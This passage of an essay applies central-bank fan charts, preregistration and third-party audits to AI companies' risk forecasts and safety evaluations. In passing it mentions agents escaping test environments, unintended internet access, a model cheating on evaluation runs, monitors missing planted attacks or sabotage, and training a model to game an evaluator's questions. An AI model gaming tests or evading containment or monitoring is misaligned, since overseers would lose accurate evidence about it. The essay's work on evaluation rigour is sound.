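The Bank drew the central band by starting at the mode and moving outwards in both directions, keeping the height of the curve equal at the two ends, until it had enclosed 10% of the probability. It coloured this band darkest, then added progressively lighter pairs of bands, each adding another 10%, until the fan covered 90%. In the example, the fan runs from 1.2% to 3.6%. The remaining 10% of the probability lies outside the fan, two thirds of it above.

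Wallis (1999), in *Asymmetric density forecasts of inflation and the Bank of England's fan chart*, raised an early objection to using the mode as the headline number, which is that it understates average inflation when the risks are mostly upward. In the paper's example, a newspaper would report a forecast of 2% although the mean is 2.4%. Wallis proposed bands with equal probability above and below them. An AI company could create the same problem by reporting its most likely result and showing the worrying possibilities only in the skew of the distribution.

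The US Federal Reserve calculates the width of its fan charts from past forecast errors. The range extends either side of the forecast by the typical size of the errors that several private and government forecasters made over the past 20 years, and should contain the outcome about 70% of the time. Policymakers say separately whether they think uncertainty is higher than usual and which way the risks point, so readers can distinguish the calculation from their judgement.

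### Checking a fan against what happened

The simplest check is to count how many outcomes fall inside each band. Over many forecasts, the 50% band should contain about half of them and the 90% band about 90%.

A finer check, the probability integral transform, uses the whole curve:

1. For each forecast, calculate the probability it gave to the actual outcome or anything lower. If inflation turned out to be 3% in the example, the number would be 0.79, because the fan put 21% of the probability above 3%.
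2. Collect these numbers from many forecasts.
3. See whether they are spread evenly between 0 and 1, with about a tenth of them below 0.1, another tenth between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on.

The fans were too wide if too many of the numbers are close to 0.5, and too narrow if too many are close to 0 or 1. If the numbers cluster at only one end, the forecasts were consistently too high or too low.

Both checks need more data than central banks usually have. Elder, Kapetanios and colleagues (2005) tested the Bank's fans in *Assessing the MPC's fan charts*, eight years after the committee's first forecast. They could compare two-year-ahead forecasts with outcomes only for fans published up to May 2003, of which there were at most 24. Those forecasts also overlapped, so six years of fans covered only three separate two-year periods, and a single jump in oil prices could cause errors in several forecasts.

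The Bank also influences the inflation it forecasts. If it forecasts high inflation two years ahead, it can raise interest rates, which can lower inflation and make the forecast wrong. Forecasts for one year ahead are easier to judge, because inflation reacts slowly to interest rates.

### Too wide, then far too narrow

Wallis later tested the early fan charts from the Bank and from Britain's National Institute of Economic and Social Research (NIESR). The central forecasts were unbiased, but both organisations had substantially overstated their uncertainty. The Bank probably did so partly because it started from ten years of past errors, and inflation had become much less volatile after 1994. If a fan is 1.5 times as wide as it should be, its 50% band will contain 69% of outcomes and its 90% band almost 99%.

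The later misses were in the other direction. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the Bank's fan charts for economic output put almost no probability on a fall as large as the one that followed, which was about 6% from peak to trough. In late 2022, inflation reached 11.1%, which the Bank of England's *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026) puts at more than 8 percentage points above the Bank's mid-2021 forecasts. If forecast errors were normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 2 points, the chance of an overshoot of 8 points or more would be about 1 in 30,000.

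*Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that, despite these large errors, the Bank's inflation forecasts were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. But a forecaster can be as accurate as its rivals and still be much too confident, because accuracy is judged on the central forecast rather than the bands around it. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) tested the bands and found the inflation fans relatively well calibrated and the output fans less so. A statistical method that estimates each part of the range directly from economic data did better than the fans in some respects, especially for extreme outcomes.

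A fan based on past errors will tend to be too wide after conditions become calmer and too narrow before they become more volatile. Its width also depends on which errors the forecaster counts. The Bank's current fans use errors since 2004 but exclude those made during the pandemic, because it was exceptional. This is reasonable, but it means the 90% band applies only to ordinary times. An AI company that excluded its own exceptional failures would also get a narrower fan.

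### Why the Bank turned to scenarios

After the inflation surge, the Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. In *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, Bernanke (2024) recommended getting rid of the fan charts. He thought it was defensible to start from past forecast errors. His main complaint was that the committee's subsequent changes to the width and skew seemed to have little or no basis in data and so conveyed "a false sense of precision". The committee also carried these judgements over from one forecast to the next.

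The fans for inflation, unemployment and growth should also be consistent with one another, because a shock to one affects the others. Bernanke thought this would take hundreds of simulations, which he considered impractical. Most of the journalists and market participants he interviewed saw little value in the charts, and the media rarely showed them.

The skew mattered most in late 2022. Exante Data's *Who knew about the skew?* quotes the Bank's deputy governor Dave Ramsden, who said in November that the inflation fan had a "historically large skew". The skew was how the Bank quantified the upside risk. According to the article's subtitle, the chart helped hide "mortgage dominance" over the Bank, meaning the pull of mortgage borrowers on its decisions. Whether or not it did, outsiders had no data to check the size of the skew.

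The central line was also a problem because it rested on assumptions about interest rates and government policy rather than forecasts of them. The Bank assumes that rates will follow the path implied by financial markets and that the government will do what it has announced. In February 2021 it therefore assumed that the government's furlough scheme would end and projected high unemployment, although most people expected an extension. If the forecasters don't believe the central line, the fan around it can't honestly represent their uncertainty.

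The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations. One was to publish more scenarios, which describe what would happen under particular assumptions. In April 2026, during an energy shock caused by conflict in the Middle East, the Bank published three scenarios and no central forecast. It had last omitted a central forecast in May 2020, at the start of the pandemic, but even then it published a single illustrative path.

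Scenarios explain a specific danger better than a fan chart does. Millard (2026), in *Scenario Analysis as a Tool for Communicating Risks in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, concludes that scenarios work best for distinct risks that a forecaster can tell a story about, and that fan charts are useful for general uncertainty. The BIS, an international organisation of central banks, makes a similar distinction. Former members of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee have backed the Bank's use of scenarios, according to Central Banking's *BoE's scenarios are best way forward, say ex-MPC members*.

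But a scenario without a probability can't be wrong. The Bank of England's July 2026 *Monetary Policy Report* put inflation in the third quarter of 2027 at 2.6% in its central projection, 2.4% in a milder scenario and 4.1% in an adverse one. If the actual figure is 3.3%, nobody will be able to say whether the Bank gave the adverse scenario too much weight or too little.

By July, the Bank had restored the central projection and the fan around it. It now bases the fan's width only on past errors and presents its view of the risks through the scenarios and in words, rather than through the skew. The fan therefore no longer includes the judgement that Bernanke criticised. In *Communicating Uncertainty in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, Millard (2026) similarly thinks that fans based on past errors are still useful, and that forecasters could adjust the width using surveys of uncertainty, but finds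 no convincing way to set the skew. Millard also tested the NIESR's own fans, which did not fully match its past errors.

### The case for keeping the fan

Alan Taylor (2026), a member of the MPC, defended the fan chart in his June speech *Central reservations*. He argued that even without the chart, "the fan is still there", because forecasts stay just as uncertain when the Bank stops drawing the bands. A bare line might look more precise than it is, and the Bank would then lose credibility when an ordinary error followed. Taylor blamed the chart's poor reputation mainly on its inputs, since the central forecast and the skew were sometimes wrong and the Bank had mixed statistics with ad hoc judgement.

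Taylor also thought that scenarios depend on a central forecast, because a forecaster has to know what each scenario departs from. The three April scenarios varied both energy prices and the reaction of wages and other prices. Taylor filled in the other six combinations, which showed that energy prices accounted for most of the difference between scenarios in the first year. He suggested giving the public some guidance on how likely the scenarios are.

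Taylor cited an experiment from *Anchors aweigh?* (McMahon, Naylor and colleagues, 2026). Naylor, who works at the Bank, also helped prepare the speech. The researchers first showed different charts to 300 members of the public and 75 experts. People found a simple forecast line easiest to understand, but half of the public thought it showed little uncertainty, when it gave no information about uncertainty. When asked how likely inflation was to be within a certain range, more than three quarters of the public read a specific probability from a chart that didn't give one. When shown the fan chart, about half of the public chose the correct answer.

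In the second part, 1,600 people forecast inflation in a simulated economy. Some saw the central bank's forecast as a line, and others saw a fan with a 70% or 90% band. They then learned that the bank's forecast had missed, and could revise their own forecasts. At first, the line kept people's expectations slightly closer to the bank's forecast. After a miss, expectations moved away from the bank's forecast, especially when the miss was large and took inflation further from where the bank expected it to settle. The fan substantially reduced this movement. It also gave people a more realistic idea of how uncertain inflation was, particularly when it showed the 90% band.

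An earlier laboratory experiment, reported in *Should central banks communicate uncertainty in their projections?* (Rholes and Petersen, 2020), found that precise projections managed expectations better than projections with a range, and reduced disagreement. Ryan Rholes worked on both studies, and their results are compatible if showing a range slightly lowers trust at first but protects it when a forecast proves wrong.

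For an AI company, that protection has value only if outsiders will learn about its mistakes. The experiment also used fans that were calibrated by design, so the 90% band contained 90% of the simulated outcomes. It doesn't show what happens to trust when a forecaster publishes a narrow fan and outcomes keep falling outside it.

### Publishing the errors

In January 2026 the Bank began publicly reviewing its own past forecasts, a separate practice that Bernanke had also encouraged. The Forecast Evaluation Report tests them for accuracy (the size of the errors), bias (a tendency to miss in one direction) and efficiency (whether they made the best use of the information available at the time). These tests cover the central forecast, so the bands still need a separate check.

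The Bank of England compared its forecasts with simple statistical models and a survey of outside forecasters, and found that none of these alternatives would have done better over the past decade. But it also reported that it had overpredicted unemployment since 2015, that its wage forecasts showed signs of bias, and that its medium-term inflation forecasts were repeatedly too low after 2022. It published the code for its tests so that others could examine them.

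The Bank calculates that unexpected energy prices account for about half of the peak inflation error, and that other global factors explain most of the rest. This breakdown helps it decide which parts of its models to fix, but it doesn't excuse a narrow range, because the range was supposed to allow for surprises in energy prices too.

AI companies could publish their past errors without first agreeing to publish fan charts. Each risk report could list the previous report's forecasts and its judgments about whether models had crossed risk thresholds, along with how each turned out. The EU's code of practice already asks signatories to consider how accurate similar assessments have been, and a published list would let outsiders check that accuracy themselves. It would also reveal any consistent errors in one direction, which are hard to see in a single document.

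### A fan for an AI test

Fan charts suit test scores and METR's time horizon because forecasters can predict these measures repeatedly and later check the results, as they do with inflation. AI companies have an advantage over central banks because they release models often and so see outcomes quickly.

The Bank of England doesn't measure inflation itself, but an AI company usually runs its own tests and could change the prompts or tools to bring a score within its forecast range. An outside evaluator would therefore have to run the test with settings fixed in advance. The company should also write down what its forecast assumes, for instance about computing power, so that it can't invent an excuse if the forecast is wrong.

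Companies don't start with a long record of forecast errors, but they can construct one by applying a simple rule, such as continuing the recent trend, to older models and recording how far the rule missed each time. If progress has since sped up, as METR found at Anthropic, errors from the slower period will give a fan that is too narrow. A company could then widen the fan, provided it also published the unadjusted version.

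Suppose Anthropic had published a fan chart in September 2026 of future scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, on which Claude Mythos 5.1 had scored 58%. An evaluator would give the same questions to the company's newest top model after three, six and twelve months, with the biology safeguards switched off so that refusals didn't lower the score. The numbers here are invented.

| Months ahead | Most likely score | 50% band | 90% band |
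|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 60% | 59% to 64% | 57% to 67% |
| 6 | 62% | 61% to 67% | 58% to 73% |
| 12 | 66% | 65% to 73% | 60% to 80% |

The twelve-month row uses a two-piece normal with a lower spread of 4 points and an upper spread of 8, because an unexpected advance could raise the score a lot, while a new top model is unlikely to do much worse than the old one. The bands leave equal probability on each side, as Wallis proposed. They show about a 5% chance of a score above 80% within a year. If 80% were a capability threshold, the company would have stated the probability of needing stronger safeguards long before it had to decide whether a particular model needed them.

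Suppose the evaluator measures 74% a year later. This is outside the 50% band but inside the 90% band, and the probability integral transform is 0.79. The interval score penalizes both width and misses, and the 90% band's penalty is 20 points. A more confident forecast with half the spread would have had a 90% band from 63% to 73% and a penalty of 30 points, 10 for the width and 20 for missing by one percentage point. But if the evaluator had measured 72%, the narrower forecast would have had the smaller penalty, 10 points compared with 20.

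Only a longer record can show whether the bands contain outcomes as often as claimed. If a company's 90% bands do contain 90% of outcomes, the probability that five or more of 20 independent forecasts miss is about 4%. If the bands contain only 70% of outcomes, that probability rises to about 76%. Twenty forecasts would therefore reveal most companies that were this overconfident.

With one forecast per quarter, collecting 20 would take five years. A company could forecast its scores on 20 tests at once, but a surprisingly strong model would exceed most of those forecasts. If the correlation between the errors was 0.5, the design effect would be 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, and the 20 forecasts would provide about as much information as two independent ones. Pooling several companies' forecasts would help, though less if the whole industry speeds up at once.

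A company could also forecast when a model will cross a threshold, for example by giving a 10% chance by March, 50% by September and 90% by the end of the following year. But it is hard to decide when a model has crossed one. Anthropic said it had not yet reached its threshold for automated research, while METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had. A company that decides this for itself could make a late forecast come true by delaying the announcement, so the outside evaluator would also have to decide when the threshold was crossed.

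### Rare catastrophes

Fan charts are of little use for the most important risk in AI companies' risk reports, which is a rare catastrophe. A 90% fan doesn't show the most extreme 10% of outcomes, and a catastrophe with a one-in-a-thousand chance would be far outside the coloured bands. Past errors can't be used to estimate its probability if nothing like it has happened before. The Bank's fans were least reliable for extreme events even though it had decades of inflation data.

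Scenarios can at least show the reasoning. A company could describe what would happen if its monitoring missed most sabotage attempts, and which other safeguards would then have to work. But it would struggle to say how likely this was. The Bank could place its most severe April scenario at roughly the 95th percentile of energy prices because the prices of oil and gas options imply probabilities, but there is no comparable source of probabilities for AI sabotage.

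Fan charts would be better used to forecast the smaller failures that might precede a catastrophe, such as how often agents get out of their test environment or what share of planted attacks the monitors miss. These failures happen often enough to count, but a company can only count the ones it notices. If a fan chart had predicted almost no escapes, it would have looked accurate when scored against Anthropic's count from before the company discovered its models' unintended internet access.

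## Preregistration as a remedy

A company that publishes a fan chart could still decide, after seeing the results, which prompts to count and which failed runs to leave out. Preregistration limits this freedom by having researchers record their hypothesis, main measure and planned analysis in a dated document before they collect data. Medical researchers do this in registries such as ClinicalTrials.gov, and psychologists often use websites such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework.

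### How late choices produce false findings

Suppose a treatment does nothing, and a researcher tests it at the usual 5% significance level. A single analysis has a 5% chance of finding an effect anyway. If the researcher runs ten independent analyses, the chance that at least one finds an effect is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ = 40%

Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure is usually below 40%, but it can still be far above 5%. As with the best of ten prompts, readers who see only the chosen analysis can't tell how many others the researcher tried.

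*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes the case of Brian Wansink's food laboratory at Cornell. Its researchers frequently sliced and reanalysed their data until significant effects appeared, and journals retracted 18 of their papers. Researchers can also make this mistake innocently, because many choices look reasonable once they have the data.

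In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and accepts the paper before the research begins (Chambers and Tzavella, 2021). The journal can't later reject the paper for having a dull result, and reviewers can point out a weak design while there is still time to fix it.

### When "no effect" is the convenient result

A drug company wants its trial to find an effect, whereas an AI company testing whether its model helps people make weapons would rather find none. The AI company can usually get that result by running a small study, without having to run ten analyses.

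Suppose 10% of novices can complete a task using only the internet, and a model raises this to 20%. With 25 people in each group, a standard one-sided test will detect the doubling only about one time in four. If the company also corrects for ten comparisons, which lowers the significance level to 0.5%, the test will detect it about one time in twenty. A company that preregistered every detail of this study could still truthfully report "no significant effect" in most cases.

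A plan for a safety test has to fix the sample size, the smallest effect that would matter, and which upper bound the company will report. The company can then say an effect is too small to matter only if the upper bound is below the size it named in advance.

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) used a two-sided version of this rule, called equivalence testing. It measured how safety scores change when a model works inside a scaffold, which is software that organises its work into steps. Gringras decided in advance to treat a change of up to 2 percentage points in either direction as negligible. One common scaffold lowered scores by an average of 0.8 points, which was statistically significant, but Gringras could still conclude that the drop was within the margin. This is a much stronger finding than "no significant effect", because a study that was too small could not have produced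 it.

### What registration changed in medicine and psychology

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 later trials. All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, were registered before publication.

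Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than the main one. If their researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after the trial, the success rate might have been similar to that of the earlier trials.

Kaplan and Irvin warn that they can't show registration caused the drop. Ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show a benefit, and the funding institute had become more involved in running trials. They did rule out some other explanations. For example, researchers compared treatments with placebos about as often in both periods.

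*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel et al., 2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with 152 ordinary papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers but only 44% of the registered reports. Some of this gap may arise because researchers prefer registered reports for claims they already doubt.

Preregistration without advance review has a weaker record. *Preregistration in practice* (van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, 2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies, excluding registered reports, with 193 similar studies that were not preregistered. The preregistered studies had larger samples and more often included an advance calculation of how many participants were needed, but they did not have a lower share of positive results or smaller effects. Larger samples detect more real effects, which could have hidden a fall in false positives.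 Still, the comparison gives no robust evidence that preregistration without review stops researchers from choosing analyses after seeing the data.

The larger samples may be the more valuable result for AI companies, because a test with a small sample can easily miss a danger. The contrast with registered reports also suggests that someone other than the company should review the plan before testing begins.

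### Plans that nobody checks

Researchers often depart from their preregistered plans without telling readers. Claesen, Gomes and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing dream to reality*, checked 27 preregistered studies that had earned a badge from the journal *Psychological Science*. Two followed their plans completely, one disclosed every departure, and nine disclosed none of their departures.

Medicine has had the same trouble despite its longer experience with preregistration. Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, compared trials in five leading medical journals with their registered outcomes and sent the journals correction letters about 58 of them. According to *Influence of peer review on the reporting of primary outcome(s)*, reports of the 67 trials they checked left out 354 planned outcomes and added 357 new ones without disclosing the change, or more than five of each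 per trial. Many of these were minor outcomes, but a review of 27 studies, cited in *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials*, found that even the main outcome differed from the registered one in a median of 31% of trials.

In 2024, the journal *Nature Human Behaviour* retracted a paper about good research practice. The paper, published in 2023, reported that four laboratories had discovered 16 new findings and replicated them at a high rate. UC Santa Barbara credited methods that included preregistration and large samples. The retraction notice, quoted in *An own-goal in replication science* (2024), cites a "lack of preregistration for measures and analyses supporting the titular claim", although the paper had said they were preregistered. According to the statistics blog post *Well, today we find our heroes flying along smoothly…* (2024), the investigation began with a critique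 by two outside researchers and took more than seven months.

The word "preregistered" in a system card would prove little by itself. Someone with access to both the plan and the report has to compare them.

### The dispute over OpenAI's 2024 biology study

OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), an early AI safety study, shows what can happen without a registered main test. In the study, 50 biology experts and 50 students answered questions about biological threats. All of them could use the internet, and OpenAI randomly chose half of each group to use GPT-4 as well. On a 10-point accuracy scale, average scores were higher with GPT-4 by 0.88 points for experts and 0.25 for students. OpenAI reported that neither difference was statistically significant and that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift".

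OpenAI used a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 comparisons, so a full correction would lower the level from 5% to 0.1%. With 25 people per group, a study has a good chance of detecting a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations at the 5% level, but at the 0.1% level the difference has to be about 1.1 standard deviations. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the difference would have been significant if it had assessed only total accuracy and so had not needed the correction.

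The psychologist Gary Marcus objected that the correction is meant for researchers who search many unrelated comparisons for a significant result. This study had one obvious question, whether the model made people more accurate. He thought OpenAI had probably underreported the risk by accident and called for a larger follow-up with a single preregistered test.

Marcus was probably right about the main question, but some of the other evidence in the critique is weaker than it looks. Experts did better with GPT-4 on all five tasks, and Marcus compared this to five coins all landing tails, which has a 1 in 32 chance. Unlike coin tosses, though, the results were not independent, because the same people did all five tasks. Marcus also pointed out that four experts with GPT-4 reached a high score on one task, compared with one expert without it. Luck alone would produce a split at least that favourable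 to GPT-4 about 17% of the time.

A dated plan naming total accuracy as the main measure would have settled which test counted. Without one, each side could choose an analysis after seeing the data. Walsh (2024) also pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the same differences could have been statistically significant with more participants.

The phrase "at most" is a claim about an upper bound. If experts' scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points (an invented figure), the 95% interval around 0.88 would run from about 0 to 1.7. OpenAI would then have had to argue that 1.7 points was mild. To its credit, it wrote that missing a real danger may be far worse than a false alarm, and that standard statistics are designed mostly to prevent false alarms.

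### A registered laboratory trial

The research organisation Active Site ran a much larger study in the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The study randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. Participants worked in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. The registered main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

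Four of the 77 people with AI models completed the task (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The upper end of the interval means AI models might have raised the completion rate from 6.6% to about 17%, a possibility a company could leave out by summarising the result as "no significant effect".

The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. The researchers had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without AI models and 40.4% with them, which would have given them a 90% chance of detecting the difference. In a companion study, experts and skilled forecasters predicted 12% and 27%. Both sets of figures were far too high. However, the trial can't show that the forecasters were wrong about the effect of AI, since their predicted ratio of 2.25 is inside the interval.

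With completion rates this low, a trial would need roughly 500 people per group to have a 90% chance of ruling out a doubling of the completion rate, even if the models made no difference. A company that registered a smaller trial would very likely get a reassuring headline result with an interval too wide to be informative.

Registration helped readers rank the other results. In one of the three core tasks, 68.8% of people with AI models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the figures were 79.7% and 62.5%, and the difference was significant. The researchers tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple comparisons, so chance alone could produce at least one significant result about 19% of the time, even before they looked at a second set of participants. A writer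 could have led with the result for regular attenders to raise alarm, or omitted it to reassure people, but readers know from the registered plan that it was secondary.

After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues also combined all the tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they labelled post hoc. They estimated that AI models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis uses more of the data than the registered outcome does and may give the better estimate, but it deserves less trust than if they had registered it.

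The researchers registered the detailed analysis plan after the trial had started, replaced a statistical test that doesn't work well with so few successes, and cut the passing mark for one task to a fifth of its original value. But they made these changes before they knew who had used AI models, so they couldn't have chosen the changes to favour either group. An AI company could do the same by having someone hide which model produced which answers until the analysis is final.

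The choice of outcome can matter more than any of these details. In a computer-based study from the same month, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI models raised novices' accuracy on biology questions from about 5% to over 17%. A company that ran both kinds of study could choose afterwards which one to emphasise. A preregistered plan would prevent this, but it wouldn't establish which study is the better guide to danger. Both studies also provide little evidence about today's models, which are much more capable than those of mid-2025.

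### Registered tests of the models themselves

Gringras calls preregistration "virtually non-existent in AI safety evaluation". Gringras's own study was preregistered and covers six models and about 60,000 scored answers. Testers who choose the scoring rule after the test can often determine the conclusion. In this study, using a simple keyword search to decide whether a model had refused a request would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings.

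Preregistration did not prevent a serious mistake in Gringras's study, but it left a record of the correction. Gringras had registered a set of questions to measure sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, and then realised that they tested factual knowledge instead. Gringras registered new questions in an addendum, reported the error and kept the old questions as a comparison.

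Preregistration also doesn't remove systematic error from a test that everyone agrees is relevant. Gringras found that scores on the same questions changed by about 5 to 20 percentage points on most tests when models had to write an answer instead of choosing from a list. A plan that specified only one format would have produced a narrow interval around a number that depended heavily on the format.

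AI researchers can query an existing model as often as they like and then "preregister" the prompt that worked, which isn't possible in most medical trials because the patients' outcomes don't exist yet when the plan is registered. Thomas and colleagues propose registering the whole procedure and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. They tried this with 11 configurations and 20 models on two tasks where the right answer was known. In about 73% of cases, a setup that had produced a false finding on one model did not produce one on the next.

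They then registered their own experiment in March 2026 and waited for the next model, Grok 4.20. Of the seven configurations that had produced false findings on the previous model, six failed to do so on Grok 4.20. This result is encouraging, but with only seven cases, the 95% interval for the proportion that failed runs from about 49% to 97%. The method also fails to eliminate roughly a quarter of false findings.

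An AI company could easily evade the protection preregistration offers, because it has access to its next model long before the public does. For preregistration to work, the company would have to register its plan before anyone tested an early version, and then report the results for every version it tested.

### Changing models and unplanned findings

AI developers could object that models change too quickly for a fixed plan. Two new models came out during Active Site's trial, and Hong and colleagues gave participants access to both. A plan can include a rule for new releases, such as "add any new model from these three companies on its release date". Thomas and colleagues' method even relies on models changing.

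Much safety testing is also exploratory, and a strict plan could make testers miss something they hadn't thought to look for. Walsh describes a RAND Corporation study in which teams planned fictional biological attacks with and without chatbots. Some struggled to get past the chatbots' safety features, so RAND added a team with a lot of chatbot experience partway through. This unplanned team scored almost twice as well as the corresponding original teams, which was one of the study's most useful findings.

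Preregistration allows unplanned discoveries but requires testers to report them separately from the planned results. Testers can then confirm them in the next study. In Active Site's trial, for example, people with AI models got further through most of the intermediate steps even when they didn't finish. A future trial could register progress through the steps as its main outcome, which would require far fewer participants than counting only the rare people who complete every step.

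Testers can also plan for problems that have surprised them before. After METR's trouble with GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, a plan could state that if a model cheats on more than 5% of runs, the tester will publish the result under every reasonable way of counting the cheating runs. METR reported its results this way voluntarily, but a company that prefers a particular answer might not.

### A sealed plan held by an outside body

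Some preregistration plans are too dangerous to publish. OpenAI withheld the tasks and marking scheme used in its 2024 study because publishing them could spread hazardous information. A developer that knew an outside evaluator's questions in advance could also train its model to answer them or to fail them.

An outside body could hold the plan in secret instead:

1. The tester gives the body a complete plan before the first run.
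2. The body publishes the date and a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the document. Changing a single word would produce a different code, but nobody can reconstruct the document from it.
3. Reviewers with security clearance check that the sample is large enough and that the smallest effect that matters is reasonable.
4. After the test, the body compares the report with the plan and publishes every difference that is safe to disclose.

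A plan for a trial like Active Site's might contain the following entries (the figures are illustrative).

| Item | What the plan fixes |
|---|---|
| Models | The company's most capable model, plus any successor that comes out during the trial |
| Main outcome | Share of participants who complete the core tasks |
| Smallest effect that matters | A doubling of that share |
| Sample size | 500 people per group |
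| Result to report | Ratio of the two shares, with its upper 95% bound |
| Exceptions | How to count refusals, dropouts and broken equipment |

The body holding the sealed plans would have to publish how many it receives. Otherwise a company could deposit ten different plans and later reveal only the one with the best result. Sealing a plan also can't stop a company from training on its own test, since the company already knows the questions. Only a test that someone else writes and keeps secret can prevent that.

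*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) makes a related proposal that high-risk organisations register their research plans with a verification authority. The aim is to catch forbidden research early, not to improve statistics, but the same authority could hold evaluation plans. Checking whether an evaluation's sample is large enough is much easier than predicting where a line of research will lead, which the paper concedes is hard.

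If a company releases a model every two months, reviewing a new plan for each one could take too long. But companies repeat many of their tests, so reviewers could approve a plan once and then review only changes to it.

It is less clear what would make companies take part. Registration spread in medicine partly because major journals refused to publish unregistered trials. AI companies publish their own system cards, so no editor can reject them. If registration were voluntary, companies might register only the tests they expected to pass.

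### Whether a fixed threshold does the same work

Safety frameworks already commit companies to capability thresholds in advance, which resembles preregistration. A published threshold makes it harder for a company to decide which scores are too high after seeing the results. If the company changes the threshold, as Anthropic did for automated research, outsiders can at least compare the two versions.

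A company that sets a threshold in advance can still choose the prompts, the scoring rule and the number of questions after a first look at the results. The written threshold for Astra's laboratory-knowledge test, for example, did not determine whether refusals should count as failures. When a company doesn't publish its threshold, as in OpenAI's test with 41 research bugs, outsiders can't even check whether the threshold changed.

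Thresholds also rarely come with a rule for uncertainty. Suppose a model's true ability is exactly 80%, the threshold is 80%, and the test has 100 independent questions. If the company compares only the score with the threshold, it will declare the model below the threshold 44% of the time. If it has promised to do so only when the upper 95% bound is below 80%, it can make that declaration only if the model scores 72 or less, which will happen about 3% of the time.

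The stricter rule causes more false alarms. A model with a true ability of 75% would fail to get a "below" verdict about 72% of the time. With 1,000 questions, that figure falls to about 2%, so the rule gives a company that wants to clear a safe model a reason to run a larger test.

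## Third-party audits as a remedy

Someone outside the company has to compare a preregistered plan with the final report and check whether a fan chart was too narrow. A third-party audit assigns this work to an independent body, which examines the company's claims against stated criteria. An audit helps only if the auditor has good reason to tell the truth. At the start of the best experiment on the subject, auditors often had stronger reasons to report falsely.

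### Testing, reviewing and auditing

People use "audit" loosely for several kinds of outside work. Some evaluators test a model themselves and report the results. Others judge whether a company's conclusion follows from its evidence, as METR did with Anthropic's risk reports. Auditors in the strict sense check whether the company did what a written standard requires.

All three can expose a range that is too narrow. In the earlier example, a model has an estimated score of 40, the threshold is 50 and the stated standard deviation is 5, which implies a 2% chance that the model has crossed the threshold.

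- An auditor can recompute the range. Suppose the standard requires companies to adjust for related questions, and this company treated 20 groups of five as 100 independent questions. If the correlation within groups is 0.5, the standard deviation rises to 8.7 and the chance to 12%.
- A reviewer can add an error that the company left out. A systematic error with a typical size of 8.7 raises the standard deviation to 10 and the chance to 16%.
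- A tester can publish a rival estimate. If better prompts bring the score to 46, the chance is 21%, even though the range is no wider than before.

Any of these findings would raise the probability above the 10% cutoff in that example, so the company should add safeguards. The auditor's correction is the easiest to defend because it follows from a rule the company knew in advance. But an auditor who only checks compliance will approve a correctly calculated interval around the wrong number.

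### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in India. Since 1996, highly polluting plants there had needed a yearly audit. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured the pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

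The rules looked strict. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for a false report. The regulator also had power over the plants, and in the year before the experiment it had cut off water or electricity to about one in ten of them.

Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common kind of plant in the study, cost around 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they had not taken.

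The researchers sent staff from engineering colleges to repeat the measurements without warning, to check the auditors' readings. For fine particles in chimney smoke, auditors under the old system reported that 7% of plants were above the legal limit, while the re-checks found 59%. Auditors reported 73% of plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the re-checks found only 19% in that range.

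The bunching alone did not prove that anybody had lied. Plants might have cleaned up just enough to comply, or the regulator might have set the limit near most plants' existing pollution levels. But in either case the re-checks would have shown the same bunching, and they did not.

The auditors' figures were biased toward compliance and also much too uniform. The re-checks found more very clean plants as well as more very dirty ones. The researchers suggest that it was cheaper to write down a number just under the limit than to measure and document a very low one. A regulator who estimated the spread of pollution from the auditors' figures would have been far too confident.

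### Four changes to the auditors' incentives

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system with four changes:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that one.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover a real audit and leave a small profit.
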